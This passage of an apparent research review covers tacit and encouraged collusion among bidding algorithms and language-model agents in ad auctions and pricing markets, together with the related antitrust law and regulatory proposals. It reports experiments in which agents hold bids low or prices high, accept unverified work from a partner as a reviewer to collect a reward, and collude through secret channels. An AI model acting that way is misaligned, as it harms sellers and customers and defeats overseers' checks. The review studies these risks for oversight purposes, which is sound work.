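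Testing many pairs of bidders also produces false alarms. Among 100 bidders there are 4,950 pairs, so a test that flags 5% of innocent pairs would flag almost 250 even if nobody were coordinating. Investigators can compare the flagged pairs with pairs that use the same software and face similar demand but never meet in the same auction. If bids in those pairs are just as strongly correlated, shared data or demand is a likelier explanation than coordination.

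Pairwise tests can also miss low bids that never change. Two Q-learners that have settled at 0.30 and stopped exploring make the same bid in every auction, so there are no changes to correlate.

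## Language models as bidders

A Q-learning bidder starts with no knowledge of the market and needs thousands of auctions to learn. A language model has been trained on text that includes accounts of auctions, cartels and price wars, so it might settle on low bids within a few dozen rounds. Users instruct it in ordinary language, and small changes in wording can change its bids.

### What language models do in ad buying

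Two research systems use language models for ad buying. *KP-Agent* (Long, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one to prune the list of keywords on which a search advertiser bids. *LBM* (Li, 2026), from Kuaishou, splits an autobidder into two models: one reasons about strategy in words, and the other turns that reasoning into numerical bidding actions. Li separates the two because auctions need precise numbers, while general language models lack specialist bidding knowledge and can make things up. Neither paper measures how much of the industry's spending goes through such agents.

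Millisecond deadlines and cost also make it hard for a language model to place each bid itself. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a pricing experiment with four commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 112 tokens (word fragments) per decision. At $5 per million tokens, that comes to 56 cents per thousand auctions. An advertiser that won one auction in twenty would pay about $11 in model fees per thousand impressions, not counting the cost of reading the prompt. With GPT-5 nano, the cheapest of the four, the $11 would fall to about 58 cents.

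An agent avoids most of this cost if it sets budgets, return targets or keywords once an hour and leaves the bids to an ordinary autobidder. Agents could also coordinate through these settings. In Feng and colleagues' model, two advertisers can halve the price just by reporting small budgets. An agent that dropped a rival's brand name from its keywords because the clicks were expensive would be doing what some of Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners did.

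### GPT-4 in a first-price auction

The experiment closest to an ad auction is in an appendix to Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Two copies of GPT-4 competed in repeated first-price auctions for an item worth the same amount to both (1, 3.2 or 10). After each auction, each bidder was told whether it had won and the minimum bid that would have won. It also had access to its last 100 results and the notes it had written for itself. The experiment consisted of 24 runs of 300 auctions each, in March 2024.

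The study compared two prompts that both made long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the bidder to explore. One added that lower bids reduce payments and so raise profits when the bidder wins. The other added that higher bids make winning more likely. Neither suggested cooperating with the rival.

With the reminder about lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. The two bidders' profits and the price add up to the item's value, so the seller received about 77% of it. With the reminder about winning, each bidder earned 0.6% and the seller received about 99%. The seller's revenue was therefore more than a fifth lower with the first reminder, which differed from the second by one clause.

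Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners bid competitively once they used the minimum winning bid to update all their estimates. GPT-4 had the same information but, with one of the prompts, still bid well below value. A language model has no fixed update rule that makes it use the minimum winning bid this way. Fish and colleagues did not test GPT-4 without this feedback, so their experiment can't show whether the feedback raised its bids. Their runs were also far shorter than the Q-learning simulations, which lasted a million auctions.

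The low bids were not best replies. If both bidders offered 77% of the value, either could have nearly doubled its profit in that auction by offering 78%. But this doesn't establish tacit coordination, because each copy of GPT-4 may simply have followed a hint to bid low, regardless of its rival's bids.

GPT-4 is now several generations old. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their pricing experiment with GPT-5.2, and two sellers charged 1.79 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. They did not repeat the auction experiment, so its results are best read as a record of how an older model bid.

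### High prices without any prompting to coordinate

The pricing experiments provide more evidence about causes. In the main experiments, agents can't communicate and their instructions don't mention coordination. Fish and colleagues rewound their GPT-4 markets to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Notes about avoiding price wars were therefore one cause of the high prices.

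Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should have reduced their worry about price wars, since the threat of future punishment matters less to an impatient seller. The average price was 1.685 with this instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents given the instruction mentioned price wars more often. Instructions therefore don't reliably work as economic theory predicts.

The way a firm connects the model to the market can also affect prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied two sellers in a market where the cheaper one gets every customer, much as the highest bidder gets the whole impression. Agents that read the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period kept prices high. Other agents received a summary of past results every 25 or 50 periods and chose a probability for each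 price, which ordinary software then used to draw prices until the next update. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

The second arrangement also costs less, because it needs only one model query for many sales, so ad buyers would probably have to use something like it. However, when Bichler and colleagues paired different kinds of agent, some pairs kept prices above cost in another way, with one agent setting a high price and the other repeatedly undercutting it.

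Their tests of conventional algorithms support the earlier findings on feedback. Two algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 periods. Markets of algorithms that learned only from their own results took a median of 600,000 periods. Two copies of UCB kept prices close to the highest allowed, much as two copies of UCB1 had kept bids low in Bichler's auction simulations.

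### Coordination that the experimenters encouraged

In other experiments, researchers ask language models to coordinate, reward them for it or help them do it. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) gave bidding agents the goal of establishing "a low-bid cooperation state to save money" and advised them to signal it with a very low bid. In one run, the two agents dropped their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. This shows that they can follow such a plan, but not that they would form one on their own.

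*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested sellers with and without the ability to message each other. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both name prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. Over 30 rounds, five buyers valued each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers valued it at $80. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a mixture. The average trade price was $90.52 when sellers could message each other and $87.71 when they couldn't, although the margins of error overlap. Without messages, sellers did not ask for more than $90 after the first ten rounds. A message from a fictional chief executive, threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, raised the average price to $96.26.

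The $90 that the researchers treat as the competitive price is only the midpoint of a range. With five buyers, five sellers and one lot each per round, everyone can trade at any price between $80 and $100. Cahyono (2026) ran into this problem in *Sticky Collusion* when trying to reuse the market with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. No seller could gain by undercutting, and sellers whose memory Cahyono had erased copied the last price in the public record. In an ad auction, several bidders want one impression, so a losing bidder can gain by bidding more.

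Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, gave two sellers one shared set of strategic advice and had a language model revise it after each round of simulated markets, using both sellers' complete records. Three rounds of revision left total profit about the same but made prices steadier and brought each seller's profit closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The final advice was to keep stable discounts relative to each other and avoid ties, and it also worked in markets not used in the revisions.

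The statistical evidence is modest (p = 0.03 for the third round). The set-up also resembles a common agent more than two independent rivals, because one optimiser saw both sides and wrote the prompts for both. An agency or software supplier that tuned a single prompt on the results of competing clients would be in the same position, even if it never asked for coordination.

### Whether coordination outlasts its cause

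Cahyono's main experiment, in October 2026, used a programming task rather than a market. Two agents checked each other's work and could exchange only short messages. Their instructions were to accept a partner's work only after seeing its complete log. The log never fitted in a message, so an agent that followed the instructions always had to reject, but the reward usually favoured accepting. Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents accepted. Once a pair had colluded twice, Cahyono changed one condition at a time.

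| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept while the reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Both accept after learning that the reward has ended | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Old agent accepts beside a new partner, no reward | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| New partner accepts, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both accept after losing their memory, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

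If the reward continued after a replacement, the habit often returned. With GPT-6-Luna, it formed within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs when one experienced agent stayed, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. The habit also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

Q-learners' high prices, by contrast, mostly disappeared when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired the programs with new rivals. A Q-learner's estimates reflect the rival it trained against, whereas a language model's notes can include general lessons that apply to new rivals.

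Low bids probably would not persist in the same way. In Cahyono's game, agents received no feedback after the reward ended, so they were not penalized for accepting unverified work. But a bidder that kept bidding low against a competitive newcomer would lose auction after auction. Cahyono also tried a pricing market, but new agents opened above the monopoly price, so there was no competitive starting point from which to test persistence.

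### Whether mixing agents helps

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how differences between sellers affect prices, using agents that ran on DeepSeek-R1. They prompted "patient" agents to seek profit over a long period and "myopic" agents to seek immediate profit.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
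| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in goals, data and type of algorithm all lowered prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

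In Lee's experiment of October 2026, four sellers used Gemini, Claude, GPT or DeepSeek models in 11 combinations, with 20 runs of each. On a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit, markets with only Claude averaged 0.79, those with only Gemini 0.72 and those with only DeepSeek 0.24. Markets with only GPT scored −0.15, mostly because prices drifted so high that customers left. Single-model markets averaged 0.40 and mixed markets 0.31, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

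The results depended more on which models took part than on whether the sellers used different models. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, higher than with either model alone, while a market with one seller of each kind averaged 0.02. Lee calls that reduction significant, but the p-value rises from 0.017 to 0.117 after correction for the seven mixtures tested.

The two studies also found different markups with four sellers. Keppo and colleagues' sellers charged 11% more than the competitive price, while Lee's Claude sellers charged about 43% more. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The four largest, with 95% of the market, all held output below the competitive level, so a fifth agent does not reliably end coordination, at least when it is small.

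### From a few sellers to many bidders

High prices in Lee's markets often began with the sellers' opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, both above the monopoly price of 2.05, and prices then fell until the agents stopped adjusting. After period 30, these models responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about one time in five, so quick punishment probably did not keep prices up.

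Such passivity loses a seller few sales in Lee's market, because the products differ. Under the demand formula, a seller whose price is three cents above a rival's still sells almost 90% as much. In a first-price auction, by contrast, a bidder one cent below its rival gets nothing. The winner-takes-all market in Bichler and colleagues' study is therefore a better guide to these auctions. High prices survived there, but only between two sellers and with some designs.

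Bidders in ad auctions also lack information that those designs relied on. An advertiser that learns the minimum winning bid still doesn't know which rival made it or what the impression was worth to that rival, and both change from one reader to the next. GPT-4's record of 100 auctions would cover less than nine seconds of bidding for an advertiser that enters a million auctions a day. An agent bidding at that scale would have to work from summaries, and when two agents in the pricing market worked from summaries, they became more competitive.

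Setting budgets and targets is much closer to the pricing experiments than bidding is, but none of these studies tests it. In Decarolis and Rovigatti's search data, a keyword market had four advertisers on average. Agents that revise those advertisers' budgets once a week would face few rivals, make few decisions and have time to reason about each one. If low bids emerge among language models without anyone's encouragement, it seems most likely to happen in small keyword markets where agents set the budgets.

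## Law and oversight

A cartel case under US or EU competition law generally needs an agreement, or at least some contact between rivals, and tacit coordination involves neither. For example, two advertisers' agents may each learn to set small weekly budgets, which makes their keywords cheaper. If the firms never contact each other, neither has joined a cartel.

### Why low bids alone are legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* lists price fixing and bid rigging among them. Firms that watch each other's prices and independently match them don't break this law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court ruled that a complaint can't rest on parallel conduct alone and must include facts that suggest an agreement.

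Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices". In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the European Court of Justice described these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. The firms need no contract or detailed plan, but they must have had some direct or indirect contact. A firm may still adapt to what it sees its rivals doing.

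US and EU competition law apply to buyers as well as sellers. In 1948 the US Supreme Court applied the Sherman Act to sugar refiners that had agreed on what to pay beet farmers. In 2020 the European Commission fined three chemical companies a total of €260 million for coordinating to lower the price they paid for ethylene. Advertisers that agreed to hold down their bids could not use their position as buyers as a defence.

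The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition", which need not involve an agreement. But in 1984 an appeals court overturned its order against makers of a petrol additive because each had adopted the disputed pricing practices independently. A case over the conduct of two learning programs would face the same difficulty.

Cartel law probably doesn't reach two advertisers who separately install copies of Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learner, even if each suspects that its program tends to settle on low bids, because each chose the program alone. This changes if the advertisers discuss their choice. If they agree to use the same starting estimates or to give their agents the same bidding schedule, they have agreed on a way to keep bids low, and it doesn't matter that software places the bids.

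### Rivals that use one vendor

Competitors can also coordinate through a vendor that serves them all, which US lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. The vendor is the hub, and its dealings with each customer are the spokes. Plaintiffs also have to show a rim, meaning an understanding among the customers.

US appeals courts have reached different results on whether shared pricing software can support a price-fixing claim. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a case against Las Vegas casino hotels. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived a similar case against Atlantic City hotels, *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*. The Third Circuit was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

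The difference lies largely in how the software allegedly used data. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the Third Circuit read the complaint as alleging that the software processed each hotel's non-public data together with its competitors' data. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* also identifies this alleged pooling as the significant factor. The plaintiffs say the hotels followed the software's recommendations about 90% of the time, according to a PYMNTS summary. The ruling allows the case to continue without deciding whether the hotels conspired.

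Both hotel cases concern sellers. A case about health insurers, which buy medical services, is the closest parallel to low bids. MultiPlan, now called Claritev, allegedly collected sensitive information from about 700 health plans and used it in an algorithm that set payments to doctors and hospitals outside the plans' networks. The providers say the arrangement lowered what they were paid for roughly a decade and cost them more than $100 billion, according to HFMA's *MultiPlan antitrust litigation gains momentum after rulings for providers*. MultiPlan says its rates are only recommendations.

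In June 2025, Judge Matthew Kennelly let the main antitrust claims proceed in *In re MultiPlan Health Insurance Provider Litigation*. According to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Federal Court Permits MultiPlan Antitrust MDL to Proceed*, the court found too little to support a direct price-fixing agreement between MultiPlan and the insurers, but found it plausible that MultiPlan had helped the insurers coordinate with one another to depress payments. The ruling shows that a shared algorithm can expose buyers to the same kind of claim as sellers, though no jury has tested the theory yet and the first trials are due in early 2028.

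Applying this to ad auctions isn't straightforward. A demand-side platform that estimates winning prices from all its clients' auctions pools their data, but it may do so only to keep each client from overpaying. The hotels' 90% acceptance rate would also be weak evidence here, because advertisers have only milliseconds to respond and so accept every bid their software makes, whether or not they have an understanding with rivals. Better evidence would be records showing that the platform lowered one client's bids to help another, and that the clients knew.

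Google's Smart Bidding bids for many rival advertisers, but it fits a conspiracy claim even less well. Google collects the payments in its search auctions, so it has no obvious reason to organise a conspiracy that reduces them. If Smart Bidding raised prices instead, the complaint would more likely concern monopoly power or deception.

In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies that used the same booking system. The system's operator sent them a message about a cap on discounts and then built the cap into the software. The court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in the coordination unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it or otherwise rebutted the presumption. Clients of a demand-side platform would be in a similar position if the platform announced that they would no longer outbid one another.

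### New statutes and settlements

California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, has the broadest relevant wording. According to GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025), the law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price. Its definition of price includes money "given in payment", which appears to cover what a buyer pays, so bidding software shared by rival advertisers could qualify.

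The law applies to such software only if people use or distribute it as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting its recommended price. The law's definition of "person" excludes the end consumer of a product or service. An advertiser might argue that it is the end consumer of ad space, but a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument from a firm buying ads to promote its business.

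AB 325 makes cases easier to start because plaintiffs need only allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, not facts tending to exclude independent action. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) contrasts this with federal court, where plaintiffs generally must exclude that possibility. The lower standard could help a publisher that sees suspicious bids but has no access to the bidders' software, though it wouldn't make independent learning illegal.

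Other measures concern rents. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith note in *AB 325 and SB 763* that New York's law on algorithmic pricing applies to residential property. In November 2025 RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' non-public data to set current rents, and lets it train on that data only if it is at least 12 months old. Neither measure covers advertisers' bids, though the settlement offers a model for limiting how a bidding vendor uses competitors' data.

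### Agencies that coordinate clients

The legal case against an agency that lowers one client's bid to help another is stronger than the case against two bidding agents that learn independently, because someone chose to coordinate the bids. US plaintiffs may still struggle to show an agreement among clients that don't know they share an agency. A client is more exposed if it knows its agency is holding back rivals' bids and accepts this in return for lower prices.

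The Court of Justice addressed a similar situation in *VM Remonts* (2016), a case about contracts to supply food to schools in Latvia. One outside consultant had helped prepare bids for three competitors. The court held that a company is liable for such a consultant's actions if it controlled the consultant, if it knew of the anti-competitive aims and meant to contribute to them, or if it could reasonably have foreseen the conduct and accepted the risk. Under this test, an advertiser would probably escape liability if it had no reason to suspect its agency, but it might be liable if it had read the agency's promise to stop clients "competing against each other".

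Agencies can point out that firms often buy jointly. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish joint purchasing from a buyer cartel partly by whether the seller knows it is dealing with a group. An agency that negotiates openly with a publisher for several clients faces less legal risk than one whose clients appear in an auction as separate bidders. The disguised bids that Decarolis and colleagues found would be hard to present as open joint purchasing.

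### The September 2026 ad tech remedies

The US case against Google's display advertising business concerns Google's conduct, not coordination among advertisers, but its remedies will change what publishers and rival exchanges can see. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema rejected the sale of Google's exchange, AdX. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the order also rejected a possible later sale of parts of Google's publisher ad server, DFP, and a plan to publish the code that makes its final choice of ad. *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the judge's view that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed".

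Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. AdX must also submit real-time bids to rival ad servers (Department of Justice, 2026). Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work, provide more data, and stop its AdWords buying tool from bidding in a discriminatory way. According to Gallaher's *Google Ad Tech Remedies Show Need for Legislation* (2026), publishers will be able to export their data from AdX and DFP.

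These changes could weaken bid suppression by bringing more bidders into each auction. The number of bidders was the feature that mattered most in several of Rawat's experiments. The number of bids may overstate the number of bidders, though, because one advertiser's bid can arrive through several exchanges. Publishers will be able to compare what AdX and other exchanges offer for the same impression, but a lower offer could reflect a fee, bid shading or a budget limit as easily as coordination.

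The remedies also end Google's unified pricing rules. PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* reports that publishers will again be able to set different price floors for individual bidders. A publisher could use these floors to stop two programs from settling on low bids. It could also raise a bidder's floor based on its past bids, which would give advertisers a new reason to bid less than an ad slot is worth to them.

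The order doesn't give publishers the advertisers' values, budgets or return targets, so they still can't tell whether a bid reflects coordination or the advertiser's own limits. DFP's final auction logic also stays closed, although Google proposed sharing data that would give publishers some insight into it. Examples in the Justice Department's trial slides show AdX bids and directly sold ads between one and four cents apart. When the gap is that small, a minor change to the closed software can decide which ad wins.

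The proposed judgment covers only open-web ads sold through auctions, with an exception for some direct deals. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, lists search ads, social media, mobile apps and connected television among the exclusions. The judgment would also exclude DV360, the buying tool whose bids on rival exchanges Google allegedly lowered in Project Poirot.

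A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will check Google's compliance for six years, and the court can extend that period. They will not oversee the agencies and advertisers that bid through Google. Even checking Google's compliance may be difficult. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) describes an exception that lets AdWords favour Google's own tools when this follows advertisers' return goals. To check whether a particular choice qualifies, the monitor would need Google's predictions of what each impression was worth. Gallaher adds that Google gets at least 30 days to respond to a suspected violation, during which billions of auctions can take place.

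The judge has yet to settle some of the terms. The two sides filed a 41-page proposed judgment on October 2 with competing versions of many passages, including those on deadlines, access to data and the monitor's powers. On October 20, EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* reported that the court had not yet entered the final judgment and that most provisions would take effect 60 days after it did. The Justice Department may still appeal the refusal to break up the business, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

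### Disclosure in search auctions and in Europe

The separate US search case addresses price increases more directly. Judge Mehta's remedies require Google to disclose major changes to its ad auctions, and a five-member technical committee will review the disclosures, as Digiday reports. Advertisers whose costs rose could check whether Google had changed the auction rules shortly before. But Mehta declined to make Google give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches, so they would have trouble measuring how much a rule change had raised their costs.

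Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that Google appealed the search monopoly ruling in January and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states appealed in February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms must give advertisers, on request, daily information on what they paid for each ad, including fees, and, if the publisher consents, what the publisher received. Publishers have a matching right. These figures would expose a gap between the two amounts like the one alleged in Project Bernanke. But they don't include rivals' losing bids, so they can't show whether the advertiser paid a competitive price.

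The EU may also go further than the US on ownership. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favouring its own ad tools. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's view that only selling part of the business would solve the problem. Google has offered to change its conduct instead and is challenging the decision in court. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google's search business, including search advertising, "strategic market status" in October 2025. The authority can now impose conduct rules on that business, but the designation doesn't itself require Google to explain its auctions.

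### Proposals for regulating bidding software

Regulators could require firms that use learning software to show, from logs of its bids and results, that the software has low regret. Hartline and colleagues' audit provides a method, and regulators would no longer have to prove an agreement. But the burden could fall on the wrong party, because most of Google's advertisers use its automated bidding, and Google holds the logs and value predictions that an audit needs. A small shop could fail the audit because it lacked records or because its software had learned badly. The duty would make more sense if it applied to the software's suppliers and allowed for budgets and return targets, but it would still miss coordination in second-price auctions where very low bids leave no regret.

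Another proposal is to test software before release. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington suggested banning pricing algorithms with properties that support collusion, which authorities could look for through testing. Testers could use a simulator to catch designs that reliably settle on low bids when matched with copies of themselves, but the results would apply only to the tested settings and rivals. Bichler and colleagues turned low bids into competitive ones by changing only the Q-learners' starting estimates, and an advertiser could change those estimates back after approval. A supplier could also tune its software to pass the test. Tests are therefore more useful for finding bad designs than for certifying safe ones, and suppliers would need to repeat them after each software update.

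Regulators could require platforms to announce auction changes in every market, not just those that courts have examined. This would help advertisers tell whether a price rose because of a new reserve price or stronger competition. The requirement would also have to cover bidding software, because a change in training, such as adding MAAB's bar agents, can raise bids without altering the auction's rules. But bidding programs with memory could use detailed reports of rivals' bids to monitor one another. Regulators can reduce that risk by giving detailed records to an auditor and only general explanations to bidders.

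The AMERICA Act, proposed in the US Congress, would separate bidding tools from exchanges. Gallaher explains that a company with more than $20 billion in digital advertising revenue could own an exchange, a publisher tool or a buying tool, but only one of them. This would remove Google's incentive to steer advertisers' bids towards its own exchange. Google argues that separating its tools would reduce publishers' revenue and raise advertisers' costs. Separation also has a drawback specific to coordination, since an independent buying tool working only for advertisers has no reason to correct low bids, whereas a platform that profits from higher prices does.

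The same bill would require companies with over $5 billion in digital advertising revenue to act in their customers' best interests. That would discourage hidden surcharges of the kind the Federal Trade Commission alleges against Amazon. But if a buying tool serves several rivals, holding down their bids may be in all their interests. Congress would need to make clear that the duty doesn't permit such coordination.

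Limits on shared agents would address this problem directly. California's lawmakers considered banning pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data but dropped the idea. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests they worried that a broad law could discourage innovation. In advertising, such a ban could stop vendors from using pooled data to help small firms avoid overbidding. It would also not cover an agency that rotates two clients between time slots, because this requires no data beyond the clients' own instructions.

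A rule against using one client's bids to lower another client's price would be narrower. Regulators could also cap a common agent's share of a market. Eschenbaum's battery study found effects only where one supplier managed more than about 30% of the relevant capacity, but one study of electricity sellers is weak support for a cap on ad buyers. An agency with a small national share may also handle every bidder on a particular keyword. Giving each rival client a separate decision-maker would avoid both problems but lose some of the savings from joint management. Agencies are the best place to start, because the strongest field evidence that common bidding reduces ad revenue concerns them.

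### Other markets of AI agents

Outside advertising, AI agents may soon negotiate purchases, hire services and divide up work with other firms' agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures of such systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. It defines collusion as cooperation that is undesirable for others, which may arise unintentionally. According to the report, agents that are safe alone can still cause harm together. The auction simulations support this point. Two Q-learners settled on low bids together, but one of them became competitive when it faced an Exp3 bidder. A regulator that tested the Q-learner against only one of these rivals would misjudge it.

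*Institutional AI* (January 2026) tested whether public rules and penalties could stop such coordination. Language-model agents ran firms in a simulated market and chose how much to produce. The study compared three versions of the market: one without special rules, one in which the prompt prohibited collusion, and one with a published set of rules, sanctions and ways to regain good standing. In the third, a separate program looked for evidence of coordination, imposed the consequences and kept a permanent log.

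Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 5.6% of 90 runs with public sanctions. A written prohibition alone brought no reliable improvement. This suggests that a market operator shouldn't rely on agents' instructions to keep prices competitive. The result may be harder to reproduce in an ad exchange, because researchers in a simulated market set costs and demand and can calculate the competitive outcome. An exchange that doesn't know advertisers' values could punish a firm for having a small budget.

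*Colosseum* (February 2026) is a framework for auditing agents that are supposed to work together. The researchers gave language-model agents a shared task with a known best possible result, then let some of them communicate secretly. They measured collusion by how far the group's result fell below that optimum. Most of the models tested tended to collude when they had a secret channel. Often, though, agents discussed plans to collude in their messages and then took actions that did little harm, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

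An auditor who read only the messages would therefore overestimate the damage. In ad auctions, where Q-learners suppress bids without exchanging messages, the same auditor would find nothing. Operators need records of both messages and actions, and some measure of what the agents would have done without coordinating. *Colosseum*'s measure treats full cooperation as the ideal, so it doesn't transfer directly to an auction, where full cooperation among rival bidders is the harm.

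Ad auctions are a poor guide to agent markets in other ways too. A bidder submits a single number, which the exchange records. Two agents negotiating a supply contract can trade a lower price for faster delivery or a promise of future business, and may do so on systems that no single operator can inspect. They may also meet only once, while ad bidders can learn from millions of auctions.

The legal question can be easier when agents use language, because messages between two firms' agents about keeping prices high give an investigator evidence of contact that Q-learners never produce. Courts would still have to decide when an agent's message commits the firm that deployed it, especially if the firm had told the agent not to collude. *VM Remonts* is one possible starting point, since it ties a firm's liability for an outside adviser to what the firm controlled, knew or could have foreseen.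 But that case concerned a human consultant, and a firm may find it much harder to foresee what its software will agree to.
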